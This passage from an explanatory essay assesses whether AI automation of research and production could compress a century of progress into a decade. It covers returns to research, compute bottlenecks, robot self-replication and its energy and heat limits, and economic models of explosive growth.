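AI would supply so much more research effort than a century of progress requires that errors in most of the inputs make little difference to the conclusion. The figure of 25 times a year, for example, may well be too high. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms alone make AI about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Combined with 2.5 times as many chips each year, that gives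 growth of eight times a year, still more than the conservative case assumes. One passage in MacAskill and Moorhouse describes the conservative rise as ten billion-fold, but their table gives ten million-fold, which is a thousand times the 10,000-fold rise required.

The form of the equation matters much more than these numbers. It counts only thinking as research effort, and the conservative case would then bring more than 300 years of progress in ten. To allow for laboratories and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that thinking counts for 70 per cent of research effort and physical inputs for 30 per cent. If the physical inputs don't grow, a thousandfold rise in effort takes 1,000^(1/0.7), or about 19,000, times as much thinking. That is more than their round allowance of 10,000 but still far less than ten million. However, this formula assumes that enough thinking can always make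 up for a shortage of laboratories. If some essential experiments can't go any faster, they will limit the pace of research however much thinking is done.

The economist Philip Trammell raised a related objection, which MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in a footnote. A growing workforce would first take on the research that is easiest to do in parallel, and after that more researchers would help less and less. If the speed of progress rises with the logarithm of effort instead of a power of it, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. Once they do get harder to find, it is no longer clear that a century of progress would happen in a decade. Nobody has seen research effort grow ten million-fold, so we can't tell from history which curve is right at that scale.

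### When AI improves AI

So far this section has assumed a growth rate for AI effort. In Good's intelligence explosion, that rate would itself rise, because each improvement in AI would help to make the next. Many technologies help a little with their own improvement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the photocopier, which saved Xerox's researchers trips to the library while they designed the next model, but this feedback faded almost immediately.

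Whether AI would do better depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If they make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. Bloom and his co-authors found an r of 0.32 for the whole economy, and at that value progress would slow down.

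AI software seems to have much higher returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 central estimates for three subfields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last rules out a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill also had to estimate research effort from the number of people publishing papers in each subfield.

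Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. The averages across the three subfields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the workforce grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, A, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at today's rate, reaching that pace takes about 17 months.

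This result also depends on λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse use, and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about two and a half years. Software would also have to become about 60,000 times as efficient, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, and it might reach a physical or mathematical limit first. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when automation arrives. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's systems.

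The time it takes to train each new model could also limit the pace. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. To keep up that pace, each new model would have to be six or seven doublings better than the last, or AI systems would have to keep improving existing models without retraining them. Ord (2026) proves in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Nobody expects infinite capability, and Ord's result still allows growth faster than any exponential.

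Full automation hasn't happened yet. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems at Anthropic completed 26 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more chips or people. They use an index of AI capability on which tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. If each point makes AI research 15 per cent more productive, seven points nearly triple its productivity, which is roughly what the next tripling of efficiency requires. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 per cent per point, which is below the required 15 per cent, but they think it has been rising.

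### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a million more AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. Whether this shortage would stop an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing experiments better, but when it is below 1, computing power limits progress however many researchers there are.

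Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they measured how much companies shifted from employees to computing. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee. That puts σ at about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

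Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company may need experiments close to the size of its biggest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. On this measure σ is about zero, so researchers and experiments have to increase together, like lorries and drivers. An explosion would then be possible only if AI progress could accelerate with a constant number of human researchers, which they consider fairly implausible.

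The data are too weak to choose between the two results. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second result, because it makes the number of large experiments constant.

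The dispute is about how well small experiments predict large ones. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size reliably predict full-size results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. But this is a one-off gain unless researchers keep finding ways to learn from even smaller models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. More efficient algorithms would not remove the bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and full-size training runs by the same proportion.

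### More researchers or better ones

Another weakness of the simple equation is that it treats many poor researchers as equal to a few good ones. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The model adapts one that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019, in which the tasks that machines can't do are the economy's weak links. If AI does a share α of the tasks in unlimited quantity, and people move to the tasks that remain, total research can rise to at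 most

(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

times its level without AI, where σ now measures how easily one research task makes up for another. If σ is zero and AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people can put ten times as much effort into the last tenth, and research goes at most ten times as fast. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370 times. Estimates of σ for research range from zero upwards, so the same degree of automation could bring either a large speedup or an enormous one.

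An explosion needs AI to improve in both capability and efficiency. If AI doesn't become more capable, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only its capability improves, it spreads a fixed amount of computing over more and more tasks and does less of each. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each kind of improvement, and both returns have to be above 1.

For capability, the calculation starts from the time a skilled person needs for software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and a little under half of that growth comes from better software. The resulting return is 3.45, well above 1. For efficiency, the return is only 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

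When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. That figure depends on ranges that Tadepalli chose from patchy evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion, as the paper stresses. A more informative result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 per cent of cases. The model omits the computing power that experiments need, so it can't settle the question that Whitfill and Wu left open. It also doesn't cover full automation, because it assumes that people always keep some share of the tasks.

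### From software to chemistry and medicine

The estimates of r for AI measure how much better software gets when more people work on it. They don't directly measure how hard it is to find a new drug or catalyst. AI research also has an unusual advantage, which Chan and colleagues describe. An AI system can change some code, run it and quickly see whether the change helped. In biology, answers often take longer, cost more and are less clear.

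Software gains may not make AI better at other sciences. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become superhuman at optimising code, where a computer can check each result, while improving much more slowly at tasks with little data. AI research would then speed up much more than chemistry.

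If the gains do carry over, other sciences will get more and better researchers, but their own diminishing returns will still apply. Suppose AI research raises efficiency 360-fold, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, and the effort going into another field rises by the same factor. Assume that β in that field is 3.1, that λ is 1, and that effort then grows by 4 per cent a year. If the field needs only thinking, it will make about 130 years of ordinary progress in the next ten years. If thinking counts for 70 per cent and physical inputs grow only at their old rate, it will make about 86 years of progress in that time. But if half the time in each project goes on trials that nobody can shorten or run in parallel with the rest of the work, even unlimited thinking can only double the speed, so the field will make at most 20 years of progress in ten.

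MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to get around many such limits. It could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the remaining experiments. Companies would also have a strong reason to build more laboratories. These arguments are most convincing where research is held back by a lack of equipment or good experimental designs, and least convincing where researchers have to wait ten years to see what happens to a patient.

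MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a century of progress in a decade doesn't require every field to speed up. Even if medicine and particle physics stood still, fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could raise the average. Averaging across fields may be a fair way to count discoveries, but it is less helpful for predicting economic output. As they acknowledge, an industry that becomes more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, so its progress then adds less to total output. Progress in mathematics also would not compensate patients for a decade without new medicines.

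## How fast physical production could expand

Faster research raises output only if somebody builds what the researchers design. Today the supply of workers limits how much an economy can build. Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI would remove this limit, because robots could build factories that build more robots. With twice as many robots and twice as much equipment, an economy could make about twice as much of everything, including robots.

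### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, AI directs human workers. Good robots are still scarce, but AI can give every builder and mechanic expert instructions. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. They base this estimate partly on how much better the best workers are than average ones. A reader's comment on the paper relays David Manheim's objection that they assume a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are many times better than average, the gain could be larger than they think. But outstanding workers may owe much of their output to good equipment, which instructions can't supply. Even if former office workers doubled the physical workforce, each worker would have to produce five times as much as now to raise output tenfold.

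In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble larger structures. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines could eventually double in number within days or weeks. They base this on experience curves, which track how costs fall as total production grows, and on biology. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of fruit flies, which can reproduce a brain and a tiny body in about a week. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that flies prove physical things can double quickly, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI. Fly larvae also start with ready-made food, while an industrial economy has to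 process rock into usable materials.

### How doublings add up

Suppose robots, factories and power plants together take T years to produce as much equipment as they contain, and all the new equipment starts work at the end of that time. The stock of equipment then doubles every T years, so after ten years it is 2^(10/T) times its original size.

| Years to double | Stock after ten years |
|---|---|
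| 1 | 1,024 times |
| 2 | 32 times |
| 3 | 10 times |
| 5 | 4 times |

Suppose robots and factories can double every year, power plants take two years to double, and each robot uses a fixed amount of electricity. After ten years there are enough factories for 1,024 times the original output but only enough electricity for 32 times, so output grows only 32-fold. Spare electricity would delay the shortage. If robots use only a tenth of the electricity at first and can take over the rest, power runs short after 6.6 years, and output after ten years is 320 times its original level.

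How much power plants limit growth depends on why they are slow to expand. If they are merely expensive, builders can put more of their output into them. For example, if each unit of yearly output needs 0.9 units' worth of factories and robots and 0.3 units' worth of power plants, and builders reinvest everything, the stock grows at a rate of 1 ÷ 1.2, or 0.83 a year. Doubling the cost of power plants to 0.6 units lowers this to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, so growth falls by only a fifth. Extra spending helps much less if each plant takes a long time to build.

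### An estimate from industrial accounts

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the doubling time for a whole economy from US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Binder also uses tables of how much equipment each industry holds and how quickly it wears out. A method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann then gives the fastest rate at which such a system can grow when it reinvests all its output. Binder applies this method to the production techniques of 2017, with robots and computers in place of the workers.

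Robots are a small part of the cost of expanding production. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026), Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy can't double in six weeks, because more robots are of little use without more steel, buildings and power.

After allowing for costlier mining and construction delays, Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double in 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week its plants run. If people consume a plausible share of the output, this rises to roughly 14 to 26 months. Data for other rich countries give similar results. Binder's estimate supports Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about a year. The two estimates are not fully independent, however, because Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's work.

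The doubling time is sensitive to the cost of automation. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, it rises from about 15 months to just over two years at today's working hours. Binder writes in a later article that a tenfold rise in cost would make no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

Advanced chips may be a bigger problem. A commenter on Part 1 argued that chip production is so complex, and has such long lead times, that heavy spending might not expand it quickly enough. Binder, who had not studied chips in detail, replied that they are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables.

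Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because prices would change drastically if machines made everything. The calculation also assumes that machines can already do all the work. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

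### The first doubling is the slowest

Today's economy is badly suited to copying itself because it produces plenty of consumer goods and services but too little machinery and metal. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* (2026), Binder calculates how quickly this mix of output could change if nobody's consumption fell. Machinery output could double within months, but energy would take about four or five years under the most plausible assumptions. The second doubling would take about half as long as the first.

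Saving more than about 70 per cent of output would not make physical production grow faster, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. Dismantling unneeded buildings and machines for their parts would save at most a few months, because most buildings and machines are in use and many of the buildings are houses.

These results make Davidson and Hadshar's first stage look optimistic. In one of Binder's central cases, energy production takes 6.6 years to quadruple, even with robots doing all the work from the start. A tenfold rise within a few years, with people doing the physical work, would require AI to find much better ways of using existing equipment. Binder assumes no such improvements, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other.

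### The fastest expansions on record

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) collects cases in which sudden demand forced manufacturers to expand. During the Second World War, US fighter aircraft output went from growing by a factor of 1.25 a year to growing by a factor of 2.8. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build despite enormous government spending.

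AI computing power has grown at a similar pace in peacetime. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

| Expansion | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| World AI computing power, from 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
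| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Binder's automated economy, with everything reinvested | 1.8 to 2.6 times | 9 to 14 months |
| China's electricity generation, 2000 to 2010 | 1.12 times | 6 years |
| China's economy, 1978 to 2010 | 1.1 times | 7 years |

All the fast cases are single industries that took materials, workers and factories from a much larger economy, as when American car plants switched to making military vehicles. The US economy as a whole grew by less than 20 per cent a year even at its wartime peak, when it could still draw on the unemployed. China and its neighbours grew fast for decades by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere and moving farm workers into factories. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that even countries catching up in this way have never reached 30 per cent a year.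 This history can't rule out Binder's estimate, because no past economy could manufacture workers, but no whole economy on record has grown as fast as these industries did.

Better chips also account for part of the growth in AI computing power. Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but that growth has slowed to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock of computing power will eventually double about every nine months.

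Even that pace can't last long without a much larger supply of energy. AI uses tens of gigawatts, by Epoch AI's estimate, while the world uses about 18,000. If AI now draws 30 gigawatts and its demand doubles every ten months, in less than eight years it will need as much energy as the world uses today.

### Robots in 2026

The robots that Binder's calculation needs do not exist yet. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, because few of the robots could do much useful work. Production of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, reached 570,000 but was doubling only every eight years.

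Binder argues that poor control has held robots back more than poor hardware has. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines with a competent operator can do skilled physical work. AI systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with simple grippers. Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate a robot too. This is plausible, but such an AI might be too slow or unreliable for some physical work, and only trials with real machines can show whether it is.

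Manufacturers would need time to expand robot production. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion robots a year if they switched. Denain and Rivière find a tighter limit in reducers, the precision gears that make a motor's fast spin slower and stronger. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and the world's output of the scarcest kinds is enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume ordinary human engineers run the expansion, and they don't count any help from robots in building more robots.

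If each robot does the work of four people, as Binder assumes, making ten million robots a year would replace a billion physical workers in 25 years. If production started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take less than five.

### Construction and permits

New factories take six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well, according to Denain and Rivière, and two years or more in most Western countries. The largest data centres take about two years, according to Epoch AI. These delays matter more in a fast-growing economy, because materials tied up in an unfinished plant could have been used to make more equipment.

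If new equipment starts work L years after builders commit the materials, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(gL) = g₀

where g₀ is the growth rate without any delay. Materials arrive throughout a project, so Binder takes L to be about half the construction time. Suppose g₀ is 0.79 a year, Binder's figure for plants running at emergency levels, which gives a doubling time of 10.5 months. If everything takes a year to build, the doubling time becomes 14 months. At four years it is 22 months, and at ten years it is nearly three years, which is just short of explosive growth.

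Permits are different because a pending application ties up no steel, so builders can avoid much of the delay by applying early enough. But officials would have to approve twice as many sites each time the economy doubled. Binder argues that a country that blocked automated industry would lose out to one that allowed it, so at least one country would allow it. That is a reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would hold, but permissive countries might still approve sites too slowly for the economy to double every year. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) leave open how strict regulation would be and say high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted.

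### Energy, minerals and heat

Minerals would be unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its costs would have little effect on the total. Copper is one of the scarcer metals, and Binder estimates that the copper content of mined ore would fall from 0.5 per cent today to about 0.15 per cent in an economy ten times as large. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most electrical uses, though the parts would be bulkier. Oil would run short sooner, since building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains.

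Replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels would slow growth, because the panels take more than a year to produce the energy used to make them and the rest of the power system. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (2026), Binder designs a much lighter system, with panels of thin plastic film that last a year. It would produce the energy used to build it in about ten days, and even with the factories and delays included, it could double in ten days to a month. Supplying the world's present energy use this way would require covering an area about the size of Sweden with panels and replacing them every year.

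Nobody has built such a system. It depends on solar cells that are not yet in large-scale use and on a battery catalyst that has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimate also covers only energy. Binder thinks chips, robots and vehicles might limit growth more because they have long supply chains.

Waste heat sets a firmer limit, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin Limit, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If fusion or fossil fuels added 1 per cent to that, the extra heat would warm the planet more than half as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Solar power on the ground adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight it captures would have become heat anyway.

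One per cent of the Earth's sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, or about 67 times the power people use today. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times today's use. These limits are far too distant to stop explosive growth from starting, but an economy that doubled every year would reach both within a decade, because the first is about six doublings away and the second fewer than nine. The time it takes to build gears, factories and power plants would limit growth long before sunlight did.

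### Who would want so much

A reader of Binder's work asked who would buy a new car every other day. The first few doublings of physical output could go toward raising living standards worldwide. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings.

People would also need money to buy these things. 80,000 Hours expects wages to rise at first for jobs that AI can't yet do. It also notes that more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, which would grow with the economy, and that governments redistribute much of what they collect in tax. These points are less reassuring about countries where most people own little and governments collect little tax. But growth wouldn't have to depend on consumer spending, because companies could keep buying machines from one another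 to build more machines, and rival governments could spend almost any amount on weapons.

### How hard particular projects are

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the future of AI, expects AI to develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of taking over AI research. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI would improve that quickly, but objects that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult these technologies are to build. Forecasts of total output don't show how difficult they are, because output can grow enormously without much new science.

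Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology and defining it precisely, for example a probe that can land in another star system and build copies of itself. Researchers would then state their assumptions about the AI, such as how many systems there are, how fast they run and what machines they control. Finally, they would estimate how much time and what resources those systems would need.

This kind of engineering on paper has precedents. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that these are selected successes and that the full record may look worse.

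This method estimates how quickly a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build something, so no one has to predict what a superintelligence would think of. If the expert-level systems could build it in three years, a billion cleverer ones presumably could too. If they would need thirty years, a superintelligence might still find a faster way, but anyone who expects that would have to explain how it could overcome a specific obstacle. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of this kind, Binder's work on solar power. There is still no such analysis of Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, in which machines double in days or weeks.

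## Economic models in which growth explodes

Binder estimates how fast machines could copy themselves if they already did all the work. Economic models also include people who decide how much to save, researchers who improve the technology, and a period when machines do only some of the work. Output explodes in many of these models because AI lets investors increase the supply of labour.

### Growth when machines do all the work

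Capital grows each year by what people save, less what wears out:

growth of capital = s × (Y ÷ K) − δ

Here s is the share of output that people save, Y ÷ K is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If people save 25 per cent of output, 5 per cent of capital wears out, and yearly output is a third of the value of capital, capital grows by about 3 per cent a year.

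That growth can't last if the number of workers and the technology stay the same. If capital's share of income is 40 per cent, doubling the capital raises output by only 32 per cent. Each unit of capital then produces output worth 22 per cent of its value instead of 33 per cent, and capital's growth rate falls from about 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

If machines do all the work, doubling them doubles output. The ratio of output to capital (Y ÷ K) stays the same, so output can grow as fast as capital for as long as people keep saving. Diminishing returns no longer slow growth, but growth isn't necessarily fast. If capital produces a third of its value in output each year, the economy grows by about 3 per cent a year. If it produces its full value, growth is 20 per cent. Explosive growth of 30 per cent would require capital to produce 1.4 times its value each year.

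In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe this yield as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Binder's automated economy, which doubles in 9 to 14 months when it reinvests everything, implies a yield of very roughly 65 to 97 per cent. With a saving rate of 25 per cent, such an economy would grow by only about 11 to 19 per cent a year. To reach 30 per cent, people would have to save between 36 and 54 per cent of output. Some East Asian countries have saved 40 per cent, near the lower end of that range. Automation might also raise saving, because people who live off capital tend to save more of their income than people who live off wages.

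The yield could rise too, because once labour no longer limits output, companies have a strong reason to make machines that copy themselves faster. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Natural resources limit explosive growth, because nobody can manufacture more land. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources earn 5 per cent of income and machines can do all the work. In the long run, output then grows 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05) as fast as technology improves, compared with about 1.5 times today. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, automation raises long-run growth from about 1.5 to 20 per cent a year.

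But growth can take decades to accelerate. If capital yields a third of its value when automation is complete, and saving and depreciation are the same as before, growth starts at about 4 per cent and takes 55 years to reach 8 per cent. A rapid explosion requires machines that can do everything and are cheap compared with what they produce.

### Before machines can do everything

As long as people have to do some of the tasks, those tasks usually limit output. In the model that Trammell and Korinek take from Aghion, Jones and Jones, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth, because people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

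Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), as Trammell and Korinek summarise it, covers the case in which automation spreads faster than people can build machines. There are then too few machines for all the tasks they could do, so it is profitable to employ people on some of those tasks too. An extra machine and an extra worker become interchangeable, and the economy grows as if automation were complete, even though some tasks can still be done only by people.

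In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise at first, then fall and stay low once machines and people are interchangeable. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, but not the level wages reach later. Today's data fit several versions of the model equally well, and each version implies a different wage after full automation.

### Automating research alone

The effect on growth is less certain if machines can do research but can't replace workers in production. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines to do research, but ideas keep getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if returns to research are a third, close to the estimate by Bloom and his co-authors for the whole economy, technology's long-run growth rate rises from a third of the population's growth rate to half of it. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, technology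 grows by 0.5 per cent a year instead of 0.33. If the population stays constant, technology's growth rate eventually falls towards zero.

The early years would look much more dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The 10 million figure depends on a rough estimate of how much computing the brain does, and an estimate ten times higher would reduce it to 1 million.

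The returns might also be higher for machines than for people. As research has expanded, the average researcher has probably become less able, whereas a company could run many copies of its best AI system. Allowing for this decline in ability raises the estimated returns from a third to three-fifths. After automation, technology would then grow 1.5 times as fast as the population, which is still far from an explosion.

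Other factors could make the returns worse. Some experiments have to follow one another, and some knowledge comes only from making and using things, so that knowledge may grow no faster than the economy. Companies might also invest less in research if each invention became obsolete sooner. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, but that automating research alone might not.

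### How much automation an explosion needs

The returns look very different when researchers improve the chips and software that AI itself runs on. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine several kinds of research with production in one model. Growth explodes if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The four values of f are the shares of human tasks that AI has taken over in producing goods and services (fY), software research (fS), hardware research (fH) and all other research (fA). Each β measures diminishing returns in one kind of research, and α is capital's share of income. Growth "explodes" here if its rate keeps rising, which is a different test from growth of 30 per cent a year.

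The formula adds up what happens when the world's AI computing power, counting both the number of chips and the quality of chips and software, rises by 1 per cent:

- In software research, effort rises by fS per cent. Software improves until the greater difficulty of finding ideas has used up that extra effort, which happens after an improvement of fS/βS per cent.
- Hardware improves by fH/βH per cent in the same way.
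- Other technology improves by fA/βA per cent. Output rises by more than this, because people save some of the extra output and build more capital with it. Dividing by 1 − α includes that gain.
- In production, AI does more of the work that people used to do. Once capital has caught up, output rises by fY per cent.

The extra output pays for more chips, and the better hardware and software make each chip more useful. AI computing power then rises again by the sum of the four terms. If the sum is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, but if it is below 1, each round adds less and growth doesn't explode.

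If βS is 1, βH is 0.2, βA is 3.1 and capital's share of income is 40 per cent, the last term is fA ÷ (0.6 × 3.1), or 0.54 × fA. If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the sum is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or 7.54 × f. The sum exceeds 1 once f is above about 13 per cent.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Share needed if βH is 0.2 | Share needed if βH is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% | 28% |
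| Software and hardware research | 17% | 50% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
| Production only | 100% | 100% |
| Other research only | No share is enough | No share is enough |

If production is 100 per cent automated and research is not automated at all, the sum is 1 and growth is steady, as in the equation for full automation. Automating any part of research as well makes growth accelerate.

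Most of the low thresholds depend on hardware, which supplies 5 of the 7.54. The value of 0.2 for βH comes from the history of computer chips, whose efficiency grew about five times as fast as the workforce that improved them. Trammell and Korinek warn that this comparison leaves out any help the chip industry got from research in other industries. βH would also rise as chips approached the physical limits of their efficiency.

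The 20 per cent threshold is also hard to reconcile with the past. Engineers have used computers for decades to lay out and test chips. If that already amounted to a fifth of hardware research, then according to the formula, chip progress should have exploded. Either those tools do less than a fifth of the research, or the remaining human tasks slow progress more than the formula implies.

If the sum is only slightly above the threshold, at 1.01 for example, growth accelerates so slowly that people might not notice for a long time.

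### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, with the pace set to match recent trends in AI. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. That is impossible in a real economy, so the useful result is the rapid acceleration in growth before the equations stop making sense.

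With the values of β used above, the sum in the condition is about 1.33. Software research accounts for 1 of that, and the 5 per cent of automation elsewhere accounts for the remaining 0.33, mostly through hardware. The result depends heavily on the returns to software research. If βS were 1.5, software would contribute only 0.67, the sum would fall just below 1, and growth would not explode. A βS of 1.5 corresponds to returns to research of 0.67, which is inside one of the three wide intervals that Ho and Whitfill estimated for fields of AI and just outside another.

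The simulation also starts from a level of automation that nobody has reached. If AI did 26 per cent of software research everywhere, roughly its share at Anthropic by August 2026, that would add only 0.26 to the sum.

### When the remaining tasks are essential

The simple condition assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1, so the influence of machines doesn't fall as their number grows. If σ is below 1, each f shrinks as machines become plentiful.

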